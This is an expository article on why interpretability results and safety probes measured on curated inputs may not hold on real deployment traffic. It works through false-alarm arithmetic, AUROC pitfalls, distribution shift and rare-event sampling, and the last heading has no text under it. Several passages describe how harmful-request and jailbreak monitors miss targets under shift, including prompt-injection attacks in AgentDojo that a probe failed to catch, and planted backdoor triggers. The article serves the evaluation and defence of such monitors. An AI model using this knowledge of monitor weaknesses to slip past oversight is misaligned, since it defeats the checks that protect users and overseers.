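# Evaluating interpretability findings on the inputs a deployed model actually receives

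## Interpretability findings and the inputs they are tested on

Interpretability research examines what happens inside a trained AI model between the input and the output. Today it mainly studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and list among its goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how models will act in unseen situations. Both goals concern inputs that researchers don't have when they do the work. They use inputs that someone chose, which may look little like what users type into a finished product.

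### What researchers find inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an activation for every token. An activation is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, that encodes information about the token and the text before it. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that researchers still use because it is small and open, the activation for the word "store" at a given layer is a list of 768 numbers. The individual numbers mean little to a human.

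A feature is a direction in a model's activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, that responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic also lists features for San Francisco, Rosalind Franklin, lithium and function calls in code, and notes that the bridge feature responds to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek as well.

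The tool that turned up the bridge feature is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two layers. The encoder takes an activation and assigns a strength to every feature in a large dictionary, with zero for nearly all of them. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a sum:

activation ≈ constant + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …

Here each d is a feature's direction and each f its strength on the token. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the strengths, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Training minimises the average error over a particular body of text, so the dictionary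 is not guaranteed to fit other text.

A circuit is a set of model components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It traces the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some reduce attention to the repeated name, and some copy the other name to the output.

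A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. The Anthropic team also used the bridge feature for this. When they held it at ten times its highest observed strength, which amounts to adding a large multiple of the bridge direction, Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether some property is present, such as harmful intent. The simplest version multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and averages over the tokens of the prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google's Gemini computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Google now runs such probes in its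 products.

### Explanations and detectors

Interpretability research produces explanations and detectors, which need different evidence. An explanation is a claim about the model, for example that a certain direction represents a bridge or that certain heads select a name. A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score is high. Sharkey and colleagues make a related distinction between work that finds the roles of a network's components and work that starts from a role and looks for components that fit it.

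An explanation of a model's behaviour must correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If certain heads copy the right name to the output, then disabling them should make the answer worse. A detector only has to sort inputs correctly, and a probe can do that by reading a signal that plays no part in producing the model's output. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats linear probes as useful clues but not as mechanistic explanations by themselves. This weakness may be tolerable for monitoring. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a feature might merely recognise deceptive behaviour or might help to cause it, and that a monitor that cannot distinguish the two still helps to catch the harmful case. Nor does understanding a feature establish that it is a reliable detector, since a person can know exactly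 what the bridge feature represents at full strength without knowing how often it is active on texts about something else.

An interpretability finding is a claim about some set of inputs, even when nobody names the set. The name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" suggests a fact about Claude in general, but Templeton and colleagues illustrated the feature with examples from the twenty texts in their dataset that activated it most strongly, and they said they had picked features with straightforward interpretations. A LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the median text on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge. The name therefore describes the most strongly activating texts well, but not the typical text on which the feature is active. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos,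 2020) had already criticized researchers for assuming that individual examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate, and for too often leaving that assumption untested.

The circuit work is more explicit about its inputs because the usual procedure begins with choosing a task and a dataset. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and averaged their performance measures over them. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task. The figures need not conflict, because each depends on its own prompts and its own definition of success, but saying only that GPT-2 small "can do the task" hides the difference. Wang and colleagues also used a further set of inputs to disable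 a head. They replaced its output with the average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, and different replacement sentences would have made this a different test.

### Four input distributions

An input distribution is the kinds of input that a model or a test receives and how often it receives each. Two products may both receive Python code and Portuguese but have different distributions, because one receives mostly code and the other hardly any. Four distributions come up often in this field, and authors and readers easily confuse them.

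The model's training data, the text it learned from, shapes every activation. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data of commercial models.

The tool-building data is the data researchers used to make the interpretability tool, such as the text used to train an SAE, the labelled examples used to train a probe, or the harmless prompts used to set an alarm's threshold. The choice of data can determine what the tool can find. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them.

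A curated test set consists of inputs that researchers selected or wrote for a test or demonstration. Researchers have sound reasons to use such inputs. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* explains that the sentence about John and Mary remains attractive because the answer is a single token and therefore easy to score, the templates vary along controlled dimensions, and earlier circuit work offers a comparison. These reasons do not depend on how often people type such a sentence into a chatbot.

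The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs a model receives in real use, for a stated product and period. Without both, the term is too vague to test against, because real traffic differs between sources. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) builds pools of harmless prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. After the same filtering, the WildChat pool is 46% English and the LMSYS pool is 79% English. Alarm settings that flag 1% of the WildChat prompts flag between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts. Both collections come from real users, but either would be only a stand-in for another product's traffic.

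Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which researchers built or tested something and the inputs it receives in use. The test sentence about Mary and John, for example, is very different from an ordinary working session. It has thirteen words of correct English, one task and one right answer. In a working session, a developer might paste three hundred lines of Python and an error trace into a coding assistant and ask, with two typos, why the upload fails. When the reply does not help, she pastes a server log, half of it in German, and adds "same eror". By the sixth turn she wants a better name for one function, and after that an apology in German to a client, while all the code is still in the conversation. The model computes activations for all of the session's many thousands of tokens. Researchers cannot use a circuit for choosing between two names in one sentence to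 predict anything here until they identify where in the session the same situation arises, and a probe has to compress the whole session into one score.

Even a collection of real conversations can leave out such a session. The pools in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* contain only the first user message of each conversation and exclude messages longer than 512 tokens or 3,072 characters. The developer's opening message would be too long, and her later messages would be excluded because they don't come first.

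### Counting a detector's errors

A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of target inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that do. The base rate is the share of all inputs that have the property the detector looks for. The invented counts below are for a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, run on 100,000 prompts of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%.

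| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All prompts | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 alarms are real, about 7%. On a balanced test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the same detector with the same two rates would raise 800 true alarms and 10 false ones, so almost 99% of its alarms would be real. The percentages differ because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1 in the first case, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than true ones.

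Many papers summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random target input scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The AUROC can mislead because it doesn't involve a threshold. Suppose that every harmful prompt scores above 94% of the harmless prompts and below the remaining 6%. The AUROC is 0.94, which looks excellent, but a detector with its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts would catch no harmful ones, because they all score below the threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and found attacks that come close to this pattern.

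### Two meanings of "calibration"

Papers on detectors use the word "calibration" in two senses. Score calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the prompts that a probe scores at 0.9 should be harmful. Threshold calibration means choosing a threshold so that the false-positive rate meets a stated limit. For a limit of 1%, one scores 1,000 harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that ten of them score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues use the word only in the second sense.

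A detector can have either property without the other. For example, if every score were halved, the scores would no longer work as probabilities, but a threshold chosen in the way just described would also halve, so the detector would flag the same prompts.

A probe's calibration and its false-positive rate at a fixed threshold are sensitive to different changes in the inputs. Suppose a probe gives accurate probabilities on a balanced test set, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one in favour of harm. If the probe is moved to traffic where only 0.1% of prompts are harmful, and the harmful and harmless prompts are otherwise of the same kinds as before, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, a probability just under 1%. The false-positive rate stays the same because it depends only on the harmless prompts. If the harmless prompts change instead, say from tidy instructions to pasted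 server logs, the false-positive rate can rise or fall by any amount.

It therefore helps to distinguish the budget from the realised FPR, the rate measured on the inputs in question. Tehabsim and colleagues use the term "calibration transfer" when a threshold set on one distribution still meets its budget on another. In the table's example, a realised FPR of 5% instead of 1% would mean 4,995 false alarms for the same 80 true ones.

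Explanations, like calibration results, need evidence of when a finding made on one set of inputs holds on another. For an explanation, this means testing whether a feature still represents the same concept, or a circuit still performs the same function, on inputs outside the set that suggested it.

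## Why a result on one set of inputs may not carry over to another

The score that a paper reports for an explanation or a detector is usually an average over its test inputs, and the average depends on how often each kind of input occurs. To make this exact, divide the inputs into strata, which are groups of similar inputs such as one language or one range of prompt lengths. If stratum k makes up a share wₖ of the inputs and the result within it is rₖ, the overall result is

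R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the effect of an intervention on 90% of clear prompts and 40% of all others. Researchers who test it only on clear prompts will report 90%. If clear prompts are a tenth of a product's traffic, the explanation is correct on 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45% of that traffic. The model and the explanation are the same, and only the share of clear prompts differs. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as sub-population shift, in which each group keeps its own distribution while the groups' shares change.

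The formula also shows that a curated test establishes little about the inputs it leaves out. If nobody had measured the 40% score on the other prompts, a score of 90% on clear prompts would be compatible with any overall result from 9% to 99%. An evaluator who has a result for every stratum can recompute the average for a new mix, as long as each stratum still contains the same sort of input. But "Python code" might mean ten-line exercises in the test and whole repositories in use, in which case the stratum's result changes as well as its weight.

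A detector's overall false-positive rate is the average of its rates on each type of harmless input, weighted by that type's share of all harmless inputs. A detector that flags 1% of harmless English prompts and 5% of harmless server logs has an overall rate of 1.4% when logs are a tenth of the harmless inputs and 3% when they are half.

The AUROC does not follow the formula, because it compares a random harmful input with a random harmless one, and the two may come from different strata. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to a probe. Suppose the probe scores every harmless prompt 4 and every harmful prompt 5 in English, 8 and 9 in German, and 12 and 13 in Python. Within each stratum the ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1. In an equal mixture of the three, a random harmful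 prompt and a random harmless prompt come from the same stratum a third of the time. Otherwise their order depends only on which strata they come from, and it is right half the time, so the AUROC is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.67. A second probe with an AUROC of 0.71 on every mixture would have a lower AUROC than the first within each stratum and on any mixture of two strata, but a higher one on the equal mixture of three.

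Movahhedrad and colleagues also looked for such reversals in real scores. They compared 35 uncertainty scores for a language model's answers to four sets of questions. In 66 of the 595 pairs of scores, one score did better on every set but worse on some mixture of the sets. They don't claim that those mixtures are realistic. In a test on distorted images, all 15 comparisons that held within each of four families of distortion also held on every mixture of the families. Reversals therefore aren't typical, but they can happen even when one score does better in every group.

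### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the data changes. Let x be an input and y its correct label, let p be the distribution on which researchers built or tested a detector, and let q be the distribution on which it is used. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs that have a given label.

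Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training (p) and deployment (q), but the correct label for each input does not, so q(x) ≠ p(x) and q(y | x) = p(y | x). A probe trained on short English requests meets covariate shift when users start pasting server logs. A harmless log is harmless under either distribution, but the probe's training data included no logs, so its scores on them are extrapolations. A probe that had learned p(y | x) exactly for every possible input would still score the logs correctly, but real probes only approximate p(y | x), and only for inputs like those in their training data.

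Label shift means that the base rate changes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same: q(y) ≠ p(y) and q(x | y) = p(x | y). The probe in the earlier example undergoes label shift when it moves from a balanced test set to traffic with few harmful prompts. Its TPR, FPR and AUROC don't change, because they depend only on the distributions within each class.

Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). Suppose a provider decides that its model may no longer write working exploits for published vulnerabilities. A request for one produces the same activations and probe score as the day before, but the correct label is now the opposite. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses "concept shift" only for cases where p(x) stays fixed, while *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that p(x) may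 change too.

The same scheme applies to explanations if y records whether an explanation's prediction is correct on prompt x. While the model is frozen, the prompt determines y, apart from any randomness in sampling. New traffic therefore cannot cause concept shift for the explanation, though a model update can.

Covariate shift and label shift are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. The usual guide is whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is a reasonable assumption when a disease becomes more common. For harmful requests, both directions are plausible, since a user's intention causes the words, but the words may determine the label if annotators apply a written policy to the text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that both assumptions can hold at once when the input fully determines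 the label, and that methods built for label shift are then often better because labels are much simpler to estimate than inputs.

How much one can do without new labels depends on the kind of shift. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) explains that, for covariate shift, unlabelled inputs from both distributions are enough to estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x). One can then reweight the old labelled examples to match the new traffic. This fails for kinds of input absent from the old data, because there are no examples to reweight.

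Label shift is correctable from the alarm rate alone. A probe with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags a share f = 0.9π + 0.01(1 − π) of its traffic, where π is the base rate, so

π = (f − 0.01) / 0.89

If the probe flags 1.89% of traffic, the base rate is 1%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) extends this calculation to any number of labels. Its method requires only that the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each label to each true class) be invertible. For a probe with two outcomes, this means that the TPR and FPR must differ. The method also assumes that label shift is the only shift. Suppose the traffic contains no harmful prompts and the FPR has risen from 1% to 1.1%. The formula then gives a base rate of 0.11%, which is eleven times the usual rate for a product where harmful prompts normally make up 0.01% of traffic.

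Unlabelled data cannot reveal concept shift when the inputs stay the same, because only the labels have changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* describes this as the hardest type of shift for any system that learns from data, with no way to be robust against arbitrary changes. A change in unlabelled traffic also doesn't show which kind of shift caused it. If a probe's alarm rate doubles from 1% to 2%, harmful prompts may have risen to 1.1% of traffic, or many users may have started pasting logs that trigger false alarms. Someone has to read a sample of the alarms to find out.

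### How a good AUROC can hide a failed threshold

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 on harmless prompts and 3 on harmful ones. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between those two scores is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is 0.983. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and catches 75% of the harmful ones. The table shows what happens if the scores move and the threshold stays at 2.33.

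| Change in scores | AUROC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Only harmless scores rise by 1 | 0.921 | 9.2% | 75% |

When all the scores move together, the ranking of harmful prompts relative to harmless ones stays the same, so the AUROC does not change. But the probe may raise nine times as many false alarms as its operator expects, or it may miss most of the harmful prompts. The last row is closer to what new kinds of harmless input would cause. In that row, the AUROC falls to 0.921, which would still be considered good in many papers, even though false alarms have increased ninefold.

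Real scores can behave like those in the middle rows. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the underlying language model with an updated version, and ran the same prompts again. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC only went from 0.978 to 0.973. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 comparisons. These results show that a probe can rank prompts about as well as before even when its old threshold no longer gives the intended false-positive rate. But the experiment changed the model and not the prompts, so it provides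 no evidence about how often new traffic has this effect.

Testing for any change in the score distribution cannot replace measuring the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tried one such test, which caught most of the damaging updates but also flagged nearly half of the cases in which the false-positive rate had stayed within a factor of two.

Other shifts damage the ranking too, which shows up as a lower AUROC. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) applies five probes to 70 pairs of requests, each pair containing one harmful and one harmless request. The probes' AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test set but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. Even the lower AUROCs understated the problem, since at the old thresholds each probe flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

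AUROC can also be higher for the detector that performs worse at the chosen operating point. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compares its own filter with two language-model monitors on 4,200 decisions, 503 of which broke the rules. The monitors had an AUROC of 0.96, and the filter had 0.90. At the operating points the paper used, however, 98% of the filter's alarms were correct, compared with 72% and 74% for the monitors, and the filter caught more of the violations.

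### Rare targets and repeated checks

About 12% of the decisions in that comparison were violations. In consumer traffic, what a detector is built to find can be a thousand times rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking, and warns that such small figures are sensitive to how they are measured.

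The lower of those rates corresponds to 100 target conversations in a million, a tenth of the base rate in the earlier table of alarms. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% then raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, by Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real (the detector's precision) is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

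For this detector, raising the TPR from 90% to 100% would increase the precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%, while halving the FPR would almost double it. For half of the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless conversations.

The same problem arises in detecting computer intrusions. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected operators to learn to ignore a system with a much higher false-alarm rate. The acceptable rate depends on what happens after an alarm, since an automatic second check can handle far more false alarms than a person can.

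The choice of base rate can determine whether a detector looks usable. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict misconduct before it happens, computes precision at a base rate of 8% and counts a monitor as informative if its precision is at least 70% and it misses at most 25% of the targets. The detector above would pass easily, with a precision of 89%, but at a base rate of 0.01% its precision would be 0.89%. The paper acknowledges that the 8% is a proxy, because it is a rate of malicious requests from users and the monitors are meant to predict misconduct by models.

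These calculations assume one check per conversation. An AI agent that reads files and calls tools may go through dozens of checks in one task, and a single false alarm can stop the work. If each check on a harmless task has a false-positive rate of p, the chance that it stays silent is 1 − p. If the checks err independently, the chance that all n stay silent is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

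1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% this gives 23% for 5 checks, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20.

Independence is a strong assumption here because the steps of one task share files and context. A log that sets off the probe at the third step is probably still in the context at the fourth. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that without this assumption the rate per task lies between p and np. For ten checks at 5%, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5%, if the checks always agree, to 50%, if no two false alarms ever fall in the same task. Measuring only the rate per check therefore leaves the rate per task unknown, however many checks the test includes. Dividing the false-alarm budget for a task by the number of checks always keeps the rate per task within that budget. With ten checks at 0.5% each, for example, at most 5% of harmless tasks raise an alarm. But if the checks nearly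 always agree, this makes the threshold much stricter than necessary, and the detector misses more than it has to.

It is better to count false alarms by task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tests detectors on the outputs of agents' tools, reports the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged output. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. Gao then grouped ten attempts into each case and set the threshold so that safe attempts would trigger an alarm in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. Gao presents the ten attempts per case as a deliberate stress test, not as an estimate of ordinary use.

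### The objection from rare inputs

The arithmetic so far supports testing on a random sample of real traffic, but the inputs that matter most may be too rare to appear in any sample, or may not exist yet. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, argue that much of the distinctive value of interpretability comes from learning how a model behaves on inputs unlike its test data. A method that only analyses a dataset cannot reveal failures whose triggers are missing from it. If someone already has the data, looking directly at what the model does with it may work as well as using an interpretability tool.

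They illustrated the point with image classifiers that they had built with hidden faults. One classifier labelled almost any picture as a bullfrog once it contained a patch with a smiley emoji. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 2.9 percentage points, and no one would suspect the emoji fault from that drop.

Simple probability supports the objection. Suppose the true failure rate is r. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent samples is (1 − r)ⁿ, and it drops to 5% when

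n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. Zero failures in n samples therefore rule out only rates above roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily conversations. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million samples, and someone has to judge every one correctly.

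Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, stress that evaluation results can fail to carry over to deployment even when the test inputs come from exactly the right distribution. Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Random sampling also fails to measure a detector's true positive rate on rare targets. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains one harmful conversation on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

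The usual recommendation is to measure typical and rare inputs separately. A random sample of traffic gives the false-positive rate and shows how often an explanation holds in ordinary use, while a set of deliberately collected hard cases gives the true-positive rate. A detector of rare failures still needs the traffic sample, because it runs mostly on ordinary traffic, which produces nearly all of its false alarms.

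OpenAI uses two sets of conversations to measure how its models respond to people in distress. It estimates error rates on production traffic and separately tests the models on conversations selected because they were likely to go wrong. It states that error rates on this hard set do not represent average traffic. On the hard conversations about mental health, the share of responses that fell short of OpenAI's standard dropped from 73% to 8% after an update, a reduction of 89%, but the company estimates a reduction of 65% in real use. For self-harm and suicide, the reduction was 61% on the hard set, close to the 65% estimated for traffic. Without the traffic estimates, the company could not have told that the hard set for self-harm and suicide was the better guide to real use.

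Evaluators can largely account for rare inputs of a known kind by collecting or writing examples, measuring the result on them, and weighting it by the estimated share of such inputs in the traffic. But the collected examples are again a curated set. A true positive rate measured on attacks that researchers wrote carries over to real attacks only if the two are similar, and real attackers have an incentive to make their attacks different.

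Researchers can also estimate how often a model shows a rare behaviour on a known input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its single most predictable response, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. To reduce the sampling needed, they added a steering vector that made harmful answers common, then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely it was under the original model. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. However, each estimate applies to one wording of one request, and they found that innocent rephrasings can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

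Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskiest in a much larger deployment. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method accounts for deployment having more queries than the test, but it assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, so it doesn't address cases where users send different kinds of queries in deployment.

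The reply fails for kinds of input that nobody has thought of, because their weight and result in the formula for strata are both unknown. A traffic sample does limit the weight. If n random conversations contain no example of a kind, its share of traffic is probably below 3/n, and it can change average accuracy by no more than its share. This is reassuring when only the average matters, but not when a single failure can do more damage than thousands of ordinary errors. For such failures, better evidence comes from tests like those Casper and colleagues ran, in which researchers plant a fault and others try to find it without data that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods that construct inputs for this purpose and concluded that all had much room for improvement.

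## Examples chosen for clarity compared with random samples

Interpretability papers often present their findings as worked cases, in which researchers follow one prompt, feature or circuit in detail. The researchers choose a behaviour to study, usually one that the model performs well and that is easy to score, and write or select prompts that bring it out. They pick a few features with clear meanings from a dictionary of thousands or millions, and illustrate each with texts that activate it strongly. They then decide which results to publish. Each choice may be reasonable, but the published cases can end up quite unlike the rest of what the model does.

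Readers can't judge how typical the published cases are unless they know how many prompts the team tried. Ten successes could come from 40 prompts at a success rate of 25% or from 1,000 prompts at 1%, and the ten printed cases might look the same. If the 40 prompts were a random sample of a product's traffic, ten successes would put the method's success rate on that traffic between roughly 14% and 40%, with 95% confidence.

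### Top-activating examples

To label a feature, researchers usually run the model on a large body of text and record the feature's strength on every token. They then read the passages around the tokens where the feature is strongest, called the top-activating examples, and label the feature with whatever those passages have in common. If a feature is active on 100,000 tokens, the top twenty, as in the Golden Gate Bridge example, are 0.02% of them.

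The invented counts below show how a label can fit the top examples and little else.

| Strength, as a share of the maximum | Active tokens | Tokens that fit the label |
|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | 100 | 98 |
| 50–75% | 900 | 630 |
| 25–50% | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| 0–25% | 90,000 | 2,700 |
| All | 100,000 | 5,228 |

Nearly all of the top twenty passages fit the label, but the label is right for only 5% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Weighting each token by the middle of its strength band, since weak activity may matter less to the model, raises the share only to about 10% because the weakly active tokens are so numerous. A detector that flagged tokens above 75% of the feature's maximum activation would be right for 98% of the tokens it flagged, but it would miss more than 98% of the tokens that fit the label.

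Some methods construct the input that most strongly activates a neuron (a single unit in a layer) instead of searching for it in a dataset. Leavitt and Morcos retell Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random noise. The constructed "optimal" input may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise that the neuron responds to in practice. Even with real inputs, the top examples depend on the dataset that researchers search.

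### Scoring an explanation on more than the top examples

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated both the labelling of neurons and the checking of the labels. Their method uses three models, as described in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes from Bau Lab. The subject model contains the neuron to be explained. An explainer model is given texts with the neuron's activity on each token and writes a short explanation. A simulator model then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on evaluation text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

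An OpenAI team produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2. OpenAI announced that over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. It took this score to mean that an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour, which is narrower than explaining the neuron as a whole. According to the contribution notes of Bills and colleagues, a team member discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

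The research group EleutherAI gives a similar example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall because it covers every token on which the feature is active, but poor precision because it also covers many others. "The word 'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision but misses the cases with "won't".

Suppose a body of text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 150 of them after "don't" and 50 after "won't". If the feature is either on or off and is on for only a tiny share of tokens, the correlation is close to

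√(precision × recall)

If the scorer uses only top-activating texts, and every "stop" in them follows "don't" or "won't", the broad explanation makes no mistakes there.

| Explanation | Score on top texts | Score on all text |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The choice of scoring text therefore decides which explanation wins. EleutherAI concludes that scoring by simulation favours recall.

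Purely random samples can miss rare features. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, only about 0.6% of 64-token passages contain any activity, so 100 random passages may well contain none. Researchers can instead sample passages from every band of activation strength, as well as text where the feature is inactive, and weight the results by how common each band is. They can also improve the explanations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes guidelines for writing explanations that remain valid in a broader set of the contexts that activate a feature.

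GPT-4's 2023 explanations of neurons did poorly on stricter tests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) interprets an explanation as meaning that a neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. It separately tests whether the concept affects the model's output through that neuron. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates and little causal effect.

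Top examples remain popular partly because they cost less to rate. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues note that studies with paid human raters typically assess only the highest-activating inputs. They prefer to measure correlation across a whole dataset, but estimate that labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600. Rating errors also distort the results more when the concept is rare, just as false alarms do when a detector's targets are rare.

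### A circuit found on 15 templates

The choice of behaviour can also introduce selection. The roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to GPT-2's attention heads in the task about Mary and John describe what the heads do on 15 sentence templates. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, and some researchers who have read a great deal of web text think this exact task is far from central to such text, though this is an impression rather than a count. If they are right, training did little to reward skill at this task in particular, and the heads may mostly do something else.

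Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so different features and circuits share the same components. Many of these overlapping circuits may stay inactive on a narrow set of templated prompts. Broader text may activate them and change what the same attention heads do. An account of the heads that is accurate on the templates would then be misleading about what they do on ordinary text. Experiments on altered prompts can test this.

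One proposed alternative is to train a small model on the narrow task alone. An explanation of that model would cover everything it was trained to do, but it would be unclear how closely the model resembles a real language model. Researchers also sometimes need to know why a real model behaves strangely on a narrow set of inputs. Researchers can't learn this from the small model, because the explanation will probably involve what the real model does on other inputs.

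### How often attribution graphs give an answer

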